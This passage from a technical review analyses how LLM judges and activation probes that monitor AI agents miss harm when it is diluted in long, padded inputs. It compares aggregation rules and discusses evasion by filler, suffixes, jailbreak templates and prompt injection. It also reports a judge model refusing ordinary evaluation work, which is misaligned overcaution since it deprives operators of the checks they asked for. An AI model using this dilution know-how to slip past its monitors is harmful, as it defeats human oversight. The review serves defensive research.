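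*Classifier Context Rot* hides one short action in each transcript. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) studies text with many harmful sentences. Three small general-purpose models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) received a numbered list of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments and had to give the numbers of the harmful ones. Depending on the dataset, the harm was hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments.

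The dilution experiment kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, at values between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. Recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are harmful) both fell as the number of harmless sentences increased. The fall in precision is partly arithmetic, because more harmless sentences offer more chances for a false alarm. This doesn't explain the fall in recall, since the number of harmful sentences to find stays the same.

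The models were fairly good at recognising these sentences one at a time. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hate speech and 98% of the toxic comments, although it also flagged many harmless sentences. In the long lists, all three models reported roughly the right number of harmful sentences but often picked the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can estimate how many harmful sentences to expect in a list, but lacks enough evidence, or precise enough attention, to identify them.

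The models also found explicit harm more easily than implied harm. They generally detected harm best at the beginning of the list and worst at the end, a different pattern from the one in the coding transcripts. But the lists were only 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of their sentences were harmful, so the two results don't contradict each other.

These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a shuffled list of comments is unlike a document or a coding session. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows dilution at a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had trouble. The models also weren't fine-tuned for moderation, so that kind of training can't be the only cause of the problem in guards.

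### Suspicion of harmless transcripts

Long inputs can also make a judge too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, as judges of transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends. In the harmful versions, the agent breaks a rule, for example by paying a misspelt address or splitting a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. The judges rated how suspicious each transcript was, from 1 to 5.

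For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, judges sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones.

Some of this suspicion may come from the filler, which was extra email and file searches. An agent that searches files for no clear reason looks odd, although the prompt told the judges that access to available information is never suspicious. The samples were also small, with 20 transcripts for each length and position.

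As text was added, guard models mostly drifted towards "safe", and the judges in *Classifier Context Rot* missed more harm. The opposite drift, towards suspicion, is no better for an operator, because no threshold can separate harmful from harmless transcripts when both get the same scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to evaluate 100% of the split-payment transcripts below 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. An operator has to decide how to handle these refusals, and treating them as "safe" would make them misses.

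### Reminders and repeated checks

*Classifier Context Rot* reports that judges could identify an inserted command when the transcript stopped right after it. The paper therefore tested reminding the judge, after every tool call (each command or other action the agent takes through its software), to look for malicious actions. The reminders improved detection of the inserted commands but did not help with the firewall transcripts when these had 300,000 tokens of padding on both sides.

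This difference makes sense if the reminder works by directing attention. It places the instruction close to each action, so the judge can detect an obvious problem there before the transcript continues, but recognising that a firewall change is illegitimate requires more than checking the latest command.

Another remedy is to check the transcript several times as it grows. Each check covers everything up to that point, so a harmful action is near the end of the input in at least one check. More frequent checks improved detection, but they can't remove the effect of the text before an action, and in the firewall test that text alone increased misses.

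Checking a transcript repeatedly as it grows also increases computation and false alarms. If each check rereads an 800,000-token transcript from the start, checking every 100,000 tokens means processing 3.6 million tokens, 4.5 times as many as a single check of the full transcript. With 1,000 actions and a check after each, the total is about 500 times as many, unless the system reuses earlier computation. False alarms accumulate as they do when a guard checks an input in pieces. With a 2% false-alarm rate, eight independent checks would flag 15% of clean transcripts, and overlapping checks should flag fewer.

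A cheaper option would be to show the judge only the latest action. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared this with two judges that also use the earlier transcript. Some transcripts contain a harmful goal that the user has split into innocent-looking requests. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in the output of a tool. The researchers also measured whether the first flag was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. With Google's Gemma 4 26B as the judge and false alarms limited to 10%, the results were:

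| What the judge sees | Split requests: recall | Split requests: timely first flag | Injection: recall | Injection: timely first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole transcript so far | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes extracted from the transcript so far | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The earlier transcript clearly helps, so discarding it to avoid padding loses that benefit. Most of the untimely flags on split requests came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Such a flag would interrupt a user before anything had gone wrong. Recall alone therefore overstates how well repeated checking works.

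### Extracting the facts first

The judge in the last row of the table uses two model calls. The first quotes the relevant parts of the transcript, and the second scores the quotes. The second call's input contains little filler, and recall was almost the same as with the full transcript.

Yang and colleagues tested a similar method on their payment transcripts. A first model writes a neutral ledger of facts, such as who was paid and how much, and a second model judges only the ledger. Above 50,000 tokens, the method restored the difference between harmful and harmless scores to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, and it prevented the refusals. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex violations. The neutral ledger also sometimes made split payments look too ordinary for the second model to notice.

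However, the comparison favours the ledger, whose first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary judge had one general prompt about suspicious behaviour. Part of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for.

Such a hint can help a lot even on short text. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the most visible cases, the reply contained the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on leaks and on clean replies, rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when the prompt told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Operators can write such a prompt only for harms they have thought of in advance.

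### Fine-tuning on long transcripts

If judges fail on long transcripts because they were trained on few of them, more training should help. *Classifier Context Rot* fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on inputs of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted. Training on it greatly improved results on the inserted-command test, which closely resembles that training set, but brought no statistically significant gain on firewall transcripts with padding in front.

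The other training set used artificial records, such as a log of company spending with rules about who must approve what, and the model had to find violations. Training on these records slightly improved the model on inserted commands but made it worse on the firewall transcripts. Adding more varied logs did not help.

Training on short transcripts has transferred better. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), a separate study by the same researchers, trained a Qwen3 model to recognise conversations in which a user wanted help with cyberattacks. On a different task, spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, the model improved 75% as much as it would have with direct training on that task.

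That study also found a failure that could explain the weak transfer on long transcripts. A model trained to detect harm sometimes kept doing so when a new prompt told it to check whether the user was French, because it had learned a rule from the training examples and applied it regardless of the prompt. Similarly, training on inserted one-line attacks may mostly teach a judge to spot commands that look out of place, as the researchers suspect, and a command to disable a firewall doesn't look out of place when an agent runs it in the course of related work.

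Even so, the large gain on inserted commands shows that GPT-4.1's original training had not fully brought out its ability to search long transcripts. Better training data might extend that gain to subtler harm, but the researchers did not find such data.

### Harm spread over a transcript, and newer judges

All the attacks in *Classifier Context Rot* take up a short section of the transcript. The researchers expect harm spread over many steps to be even harder to detect. Pramod and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Showing monitors more of the history did not stop the attack, but a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up did.

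OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the three judges with newer models, and no published work measures how well the models of late 2026 detect harm at these lengths. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, but does not vary input length. The newer models may well miss less harm, given how much reasoning helped Opus 4.6. Their scores on ordinary monitoring benchmarks can't show whether they do, because those benchmarks rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

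## How does padding change a probe's score?

A guard depends on attention to carry evidence from a harmful passage to the last position. A probe can score the passage's tokens directly, but the effect of padding depends largely on how the probe combines its token scores. With the same weights, a probe can miss harmful long inputs under one aggregation rule and flag harmless ones under another.

### Six aggregation rules

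Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the n tokens in an input. These are the totals before the sigmoid, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

| Rule | Score of the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) with maximum | the largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Softmax attention | the sum of wⱼ·vⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(qⱼ) / (e^(q₁) + … + e^(qₙ)) |
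| MultiMax | the largest vⱼ for each head, added up over the heads |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest mean of T consecutive scores |

The EMA is a running score that moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new token's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced it for probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, with α = 0.5, because the dangerous part of a long input can be so small that noise hides its signal in the mean. They smoothed the scores after the sigmoid, while Kramár and colleagues smooth them before it, as in the table.

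An attention probe learns two sets of weights. One gives each token a value qⱼ, which determines the token's share of the total, and the other gives it a score vⱼ. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed for long inputs, drops the shares and takes each head's highest score. The rolling means come from McKenzie and colleagues, who used 40-token windows. Kramár and colleagues shortened the windows to 10 tokens and weighted the tokens in each window by attention.

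To compare the rules, suppose an input contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens somewhere in the middle. Each harmful token scores 4, and each filler token scores −1. The probe flags any input that scores above 0. The attention probe has one head, which gives each harmful token e³ (about 20) times the weight of a filler token. The last column shows a harmless input of 1,000 tokens in which one stray token scores 8 and gets the same extra weight.

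| Rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| EMA with maximum (α = 0.5) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Softmax attention | 1.6 | −0.95 | −0.82 |
| MultiMax (one head) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Maximum of rolling means (T = 10) | 4 | 4 | −0.1 |

The mean and the last token miss the passage at both lengths, and softmax attention misses it in the longer input. The EMA and MultiMax catch it at both lengths but raise a false alarm over the stray token. Only the rolling mean gets all three inputs right, though the example favours it. If ten neighbouring tokens of harmless text had scored 8, as a paragraph about software exploits might, the rolling mean would have raised a false alarm too.

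The example also simplifies the last token. Its activations can carry information about the whole input, so its score depends on how much of the harm signal reaches it from earlier tokens through attention.

Results on short text are a poor guide to choosing a rule for long text. McKenzie and colleagues compared rules on unpadded conversations and found that attention, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean did best, while the last token consistently did worst. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, which favours rules that use every token. In a padded attack, however, almost none of the tokens matter.

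### How much filler hides a passage from the mean?

Suppose that the harmful passage has m tokens with an average score of a, and that the n − m filler tokens have an average score of b. (Here b is the filler's score, not the bias in the probe's formula.) The mean score is then

s = (m·a + (n − m)·b)/n = b + m·(a − b)/n

The passage lifts the score above the filler's average by m·(a − b)/n, so doubling the length of the input halves the lift. The score equals the threshold t when

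n = m·(a − b)/(t − b)

Suppose a 50-token harmful passage scores 4 per token, filler scores −1 per token, and a probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above 0. Adding 200 tokens of filler, about a paragraph, brings the prompt to 250 tokens and lowers its mean score to 0, so the probe misses the passage. The mean probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

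Lowering the threshold helps only if harmless inputs have very similar average scores. At t = −0.9, the probe would flag the passage in inputs of up to 2,500 tokens, and at t = −0.99, up to 25,000. But suppose the averages of harmless inputs are normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, because some documents are about chemistry and others about gardening. A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires a threshold of about −0.3, and the probe misses the passage in inputs longer than around 360 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that limit falls to 270 tokens.

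Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran a small test of this attack, mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B. This model passes information forward through a running state instead of attention. Their probe averaged its harm score over the prompt. It still fired after they appended two harmless sentences to a harmful prompt, but it flagged 81% of the prompts with four sentences, 30% with six and 6% with eight. The success rate of attacks against the defence that the probe triggers rose from 2.5% with two sentences to 90% with eight.

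The features still separated harmful from harmless prompts after padding. Appending eight sentences lowered the average harm score of harmful prompts from 7.9 to −3.8, but harmless prompts scored around −24. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore moved the threshold from 0 to about −18, at which the probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. The probe then flagged every harmful prompt they tried, with up to 256 appended sentences.

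This result is probably less impressive than it looks. As n grows, the mean approaches b, the filler's own average, which in this test was close to 0, far above the new threshold. A long harmless prompt made of the same sentences might therefore also set off the probe. Alternatively, the sentences may have scored that high only because they followed a harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan note that text the model generates after a flagged prompt also scores as harmful, but they give no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts with the same sentences appended, which would show whether the filler sets off the probe without a harmful request.

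### How much further does softmax weighting reach?

Softmax attention dilutes more slowly than the mean. If each harmful token has e^D times the weight of a filler token, the passage's share of the weight follows the same formula as in a judge's attention head, and the probe's score crosses the threshold at

n = m + m·e^D·(a − t)/(t − b)

In the example, this limit is 50 + 200·e^D tokens. When D = 0, all tokens have equal weight, so the rule is the same as the mean and the limit is 250 tokens. A gap of D = 3 raises the limit to about 4,070 tokens, and a gap of 6.5 raises it to about 133,000. Detecting the passage in 900,000 tokens would require a gap of 8.4. As with guards, training on short inputs does little to push a probe toward such a large gap.

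Some probes weight each token by its own score instead of learning separate attention weights. McKenzie and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature of 5 before applying the softmax. The temperature hardly matters on short text, but it determines how much padding the probe can withstand. For scores of 4 and −1, dividing by 5 leaves a gap of 1, and the limit is about 590 tokens of padding. With a temperature of 1, the gap would be 5 and the limit almost 30,000 tokens.

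Bosco and Srinivasan also weight tokens by their scores, and call the result a harm-weighted pool. In their dilution test, its score stayed at 57 with up to 256 appended sentences. The threshold was 6, at the same false-alarm rate as before. They call the rule dilution-invariant by construction, which is too strong, because softmax gives every filler token some weight and enough filler will always dilute the score. The effect is negligible here because the weights are so unequal. If the softmax uses the scores unscaled, a token that scores 57 has about 10²⁴ times the weight of one that scores 0. A probe with a narrower range of scores would have a practical limit on how much filler it could withstand.

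The harm-weighted pool also withstood deliberate attacks. Bosco and Srinivasan searched for a suffix that would lower the mean score as far as possible. At its original threshold, the mean probe flagged every harmful prompt without the suffix and none with it. The harm-weighted pool still flagged them all, and its median score fell only from 46.0 to 45.7. A second suffix, which they optimised for 200 rounds against the harm-weighted pool itself, also failed to evade it.

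### Filler after the passage and filler before it

An attacker can put filler before or after a harmful request. Because of causal attention, the filler's position matters for a rule based on a maximum.

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on that token and its position. Each layer then updates the vector using attention to that token and earlier ones, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Neither step brings in anything from later tokens, so by induction, a token's vector at every layer depends only on that token and the ones before it.

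Appending filler therefore doesn't change the activations of the harmful passage or its token scores. It only adds new scores, so the maximum score can't fall. The maximum of the EMA can't fall either, because each Eⱼ depends only on the scores up to token j. The same is true of the maximum of rolling means, because all the old windows remain, and of MultiMax, because no head's maximum can fall. Using attention weights inside a rolling window doesn't break the guarantee, since they depend only on tokens within that window. The argument also applies to models such as Falcon-Mamba, whose running state carries information only forwards.

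The other rules have no such guarantee. Appended text can lower the mean and the softmax-weighted score, and it replaces the last token altogether.

The drawback of this guarantee is that later context can't correct a false alarm. If a user pastes in a phishing email and then writes "explain how our filter caught this", a maximum-type probe's score stays at least as high as it was for the email. A monitor that reads the whole input at the end can take the user's request into account.

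Filler before the harmful passage is different, because every token in the passage can attend to it. This may change the activations on the passage, which can lower the maximum score. Neutral text should have a limited effect, because each layer adds to a token's vector without erasing what is there, so much of the token's own content stays. Attention heads that attend mainly to neighbouring tokens should also work much as before. But these expectations are about typical behaviour, and an attacker will look for exceptions.

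Some evidence that preceding tokens can change activations comes from padding in a narrower, technical sense. When a system processes several prompts at once, it adds pad tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length, and a mask normally stops the model from attending to these tokens. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) left out the mask and put up to 128 pad tokens before each prompt in ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared the activations with and without pad tokens using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Similarity fell sharply in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and less in the others, with the Gemma models especially resilient.

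Padding made harmful and harmless prompts slightly harder to tell apart in most of the ten models, with no clear trend as the number of pad tokens grew. Himelstein and colleagues did not run a probe, so padding's effect on a probe with a fixed threshold is unknown. Padding could have a large effect on behaviour. With 128 pad tokens, the attack success rate for harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B was 77.5%.

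Padding a prompt with pad tokens is a poor substitute for padding it with a few pages of Wikipedia, because models almost never process pad tokens as real input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that the type of filler can matter, although it tested text-based detectors rather than probes. It surrounded the same injected instruction with up to 600 characters of filler. For one detector, a coherent, harmless document pushed the attack score towards zero, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it.

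Ordinary text can also change what a linear direction measures. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to find a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then placed conversations before the questions and compared the scores of the true and false answers. After a conversation in which a model came to describe itself as a god, and after another about machine consciousness, the direction scored false answers as more factual than true ones on questions about the conversation's topic. The results were similar whether Gemma had written the replies or the researchers had inserted a script.

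For general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story presented as a story also had a much weaker effect than a conversation. Neutral filler on an unrelated subject resembles these milder cases, so it may leave a harm probe's score mostly unchanged. A role-play that changes how the model treats the request is a greater risk to the probe's accuracy, even if it is much shorter than the filler. Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and, more briefly, ethics. Their results show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with harm probes.

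### Why does a maximum raise more false alarms on long inputs?

With a maximum, false alarms accumulate over tokens as they do over the pieces of a split input. If each of n harmless tokens exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in a million, this is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000 tokens. Keeping it at 0.1% for the longer input would require p to be about one in 900 million.

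Token scores in real text are not independent. A page about malware analysis produces many high scores close together, and a cookbook may produce none. If harmless tokens always exceeded the threshold in blocks of ten, the longer input would have 90,000 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 900,000, and the false-alarm rate would be 8.6%. However the scores are correlated, the rate can't exceed n·p, which is 90% here. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting whether false alarms increase with length than by how much. In the Gemini tests by Kramár and colleagues, one MultiMax probe flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones.

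An operator can raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, but the probe then misses weaker signals. Suppose that filler scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, a probe that uses the maximum token score needs a threshold of 3.3 at 1,000 tokens and 4.6 at 900,000. A passage whose highest token scores 4 is therefore caught in the shorter input but missed in the longer one. Even so, padding weakens detection far more slowly with the maximum than with the mean.

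Averaging over a short window reduces the problem, because independent stray scores partly cancel out. With the same filler and windows of ten tokens, the thresholds are about 0.3 and 0.8, well below the harmful passage's average of 4. Averaging helps less if high scores come in clusters.

A short request can also be diluted inside a window. If each request token scores 4 and each filler token scores −1, the request must fill at least a fifth of the window to bring the average up to 0, which is two tokens in a window of ten or eight in a window of 40. Filler outside the window doesn't dilute the request any further.

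Cunningham and colleagues average scores over neighbouring tokens in *Constitutional Classifiers++* because a single token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag an entire conversation. They also smooth the scores during training. This matters because training a probe only on averages does little to keep the scores of individual harmless tokens low. A few can score high as long as the average stays low, and taking the maximum token score afterwards will pick out those tokens.

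Smoothing doesn't remove all such errors. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes that score a conversation while the model is still writing rely too much on isolated technical terms. A harmless question from a biologist can contain the same words as a request for help with a weapon. The false alarms persisted even though the training data included many harmless conversations from the same field. He, Sel and colleagues therefore also blame the aggregation rule, because both softmax weighting and a hard maximum let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

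Their remedy first averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 consecutive tokens. In training, a conversation's score is the mean of its eight highest-scoring windows, so one isolated peak has less influence. Training also penalizes harmless conversations whose high-scoring windows differ widely in score. On biology-related test data, this method caught 36% more harmful conversations than strong streaming probes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

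However, the windows overlap, so 23 consecutive tokens can fill all eight. A single word can no longer dominate the score, but a dense sentence of technical terms still could. Like a maximum, the mean of the eight highest window scores can't fall when text is appended, because the added text only creates more windows to choose from. He and colleagues did not test padded inputs. Their weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the new method did slightly worse than the best alternative.

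A probe can also give a long input a high score because of its length. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that text length and position in the conversation alone reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for injection probes. If harmful training examples are longer than harmless ones, a probe may learn to score longer text as more harmful.

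### A one-word verdict as a reading of the last token

The margin behind a judge's one-word verdict has the same form as a linear probe's score:

logit("unsafe") − logit("safe") = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · hₙ

Here hₙ is the final vector at the last position, and u_unsafe and u_safe are the lists of weights that produce the two logits. The difference between the lists corresponds to the probe's weights, but only approximately, because models rescale the final vector before computing the logits.

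Several systems combine features of probes and generative judges. In their fine-tuned judges, McKenzie and colleagues replaced the layer that produces the word logits with a linear classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layers of the monitored model, in one case just the last one, to answer "harmful" or "not". Such a monitor reuses internal activations like a probe but outputs its verdict in words like a judge.

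Where a monitor takes its readings and how it combines them may matter more for robustness to padding than whether the monitor is internal. A probe on the last token and a judge that gives a one-word verdict have the same weakness, because both depend on attention to carry the evidence forward from earlier tokens.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much the aggregation rule matters by comparing a mean probe with an EMA probe. The two were trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. On attempts to obtain information about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the largest. The EMA probe performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest. The test did not vary the amount of padding, so it does not show how quickly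 either probe's performance declines as padding increases.

How activations are read also matters when the model is a judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes on the activations of judges that compare two answers, and the probes beat the judges' stated verdicts on all eight benchmarks, by 0.12 on average. An untrained reading of the activations recovered the verdict on easy items but was wrong at every layer on adversarial ones, so the gain came from learning how to read the activations.

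Such results don't establish what information the judge uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the word weights to earlier layers, and cautions that a model may not rely on the information a researcher can decode from its activations.

The comparison with a probe also fails when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning adds text between the transcript and the verdict, and the verdict token may just repeat a conclusion the judge has already written. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found this when it tried to measure a judge's decision from the probability of that token. Forcing such a judge to answer at once changes its behaviour. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs of answers on which a judge had not committed itself. Swapping the order of the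 two answers changed the verdict read from the first token in 89.7% of cases, and the verdict the judge reached after generating its text in 47.5%.

### Tests of probes that read the last token

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested padding directly on a last-token monitor called HERALD. It measures how far the last token's activation points in a learned harm direction at each layer, and classifies the prompt by how this value changes from the first layer to the last. The researchers appended between 10 and 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. With Llama-3.1-8B as the monitored model, F1 changed as follows:

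| Appended tokens | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Highest value over all layers | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

HERALD lost 4.8 points with 200 tokens of padding. The variant in the second row, which Mohammad and Bayazıt call max-pooling, lost 2.1 points. It takes the maximum over layers but still reads only the last token, so it lacks the protection against appended text that a maximum over tokens gives.

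Because all the filler came after the harmful text, the activations on that text were unchanged. The loss must come from the probe reading at a position further from that text, or from the filler itself. Two hundred tokens is also very little filler. The shortest padded inputs that Chen and colleagues gave to guards had 256 words, so the small loss here doesn't show that the probe is more robust than a guard.

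The paper reports an F1 of 80.6 when the monitor reads the first token instead of the last. A score that high is hard to explain and calls for caution, because under causal attention the first token's activations can't contain anything about the rest of the prompt.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines what a last-token probe misses when an attacker wraps a request in a jailbreak template, such as a role-play. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models, then tested them on the same requests with and without the wrapping. Doda measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

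| Share flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

In some of the missed prompts, Doda found the original request word for word inside the template. He applied the same probe to each token of the request and took the highest score, which averaged between 0.95 and 1.00 depending on the model, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token. The probe would have fired at the request in all of these prompts.

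Harmless prompts have similar peaks, so this is weak evidence that the probe detects the harm and then loses it. For Llama, the highest token score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. Taking the maximum over all tokens therefore flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. Doda had trained the probe only on last tokens, so nothing in its training kept the scores of other tokens low. Taking the maximum works only if the probe has learned to score individual tokens in harmless text correctly.

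He got better results from the sequence of activations across the user's text. He compressed each activation to 64 numbers, then fitted one statistical model to the sequences from harmful training prompts and another to those from harmless prompts. To score an input, he took the logarithm of how many times more likely its sequence was under the harmful model than under the harmless one, and divided it by the input's number of tokens. This method caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

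Jailbreak templates tell the model how to treat the request as well as adding text, so these misses can't be attributed to dilution alone. The sequence method might also do worse on long inputs. It divides by the number of tokens, so pages of ordinary text around a short request should lower its score much as they lower the mean.

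## Which misses more when both are tested on the same long inputs?

The tests so far used different models, filler and lengths, so we can't tell from their figures whether a probe or a judge is more robust to padding. Kramár and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, having run both on the same very long prompts and measured misses and false alarms for each.

### Probes and judges on million-token prompts

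The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, all given the same detection prompt. Flash was therefore both the model the probes monitored and a judge of the same text.

Kramár and colleagues built the harmless long inputs from real coding queries. They had Gemini recall public code repositories related to each query and added that code before or after it until the prompt neared Gemini's maximum input length. The 812 test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks similarly hide a harmful request in code. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt, compared with 0.3% for a 100-word passage in the longest inputs that Chen and colleagues gave to guards.

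The researchers trained all but one of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. They trained the other probe on long prompts for comparison. They also set the probes' thresholds on short prompts, while the judges output only verdicts.

| Monitor | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
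| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (judge) | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

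Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-attention probe for their further experiments. This probe takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

Flash and Pro missed a slightly smaller share of attacks on the long prompts than on the short ones, probably because the long attacks contain different requests. Flash Lite, with the same instructions, missed one in nine of the short attacks and more than half of the long ones. The mean and attention probes missed almost all of the long attacks, while the rolling-attention probe missed half as many as Flash.

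Whether a monitor is a probe or a judge is therefore a weak predictor of how it handles long prompts. All eight monitors missed between 9% and 16% of short attacks, so an operator could not tell from those results that three of them fail on long prompts.

### The same probe with a different aggregation rule

Some of the probes in the study have the same training but differ in how they combine token scores. The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of long attacks. Replacing the mean with an exponential moving average and a maximum cut misses to 1.7% but raised false alarms on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. Replacing the attention probe's softmax weighting with MultiMax cut its misses from 87.9% to zero but raised its false alarms from zero to 44.0%. On short attacks, each replacement changed the miss rate by only about two percentage points.

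These results fit the calculations in the previous section. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results it caused no false alarms and made the probes miss most attacks.

The 20-head MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks, but that is almost no evidence that it detects harmful requests. It also flagged 82% of harmless prompts, so it would probably have flagged most of the attacks even without the harmful request.

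The Flash judge found 94% of the requests in the long prompts, so the model can pick out a request from 900,000 tokens of code. The mean probe misses requests because it averages the same model's activations.

### Comparing at similar false-alarm rates

The rolling-attention probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash but raised more false alarms, so we can't tell from the table alone which is better. Kramár and colleagues help clarify this in an appendix, where they repeat the evaluation with stricter thresholds. The stricter version weights errors on ordinary harmless traffic fifty times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times.

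The published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 231. Converted to counts, the results on long prompts are:

| Monitor | Weighting | False alarms (of 812) | Misses (of 231) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 2 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6 | 14 |
| Rolling-attention probe | 50 to 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Rolling-attention probe | 10 to 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Same training, MultiMax aggregation | 50 to 1 | 4 | 11 |
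| Same training, MultiMax aggregation | 10 to 1 | 15 | 4 |

By linear interpolation between its two results, the rolling-attention probe would miss about 16 attacks at six false alarms, while Flash missed 14 at the same number of false alarms. With MultiMax aggregation and the stricter threshold, the probe missed slightly fewer attacks and raised slightly fewer false alarms than Flash, but it also missed 21% of short attacks. Of the monitors in this table, Pro raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most attacks.

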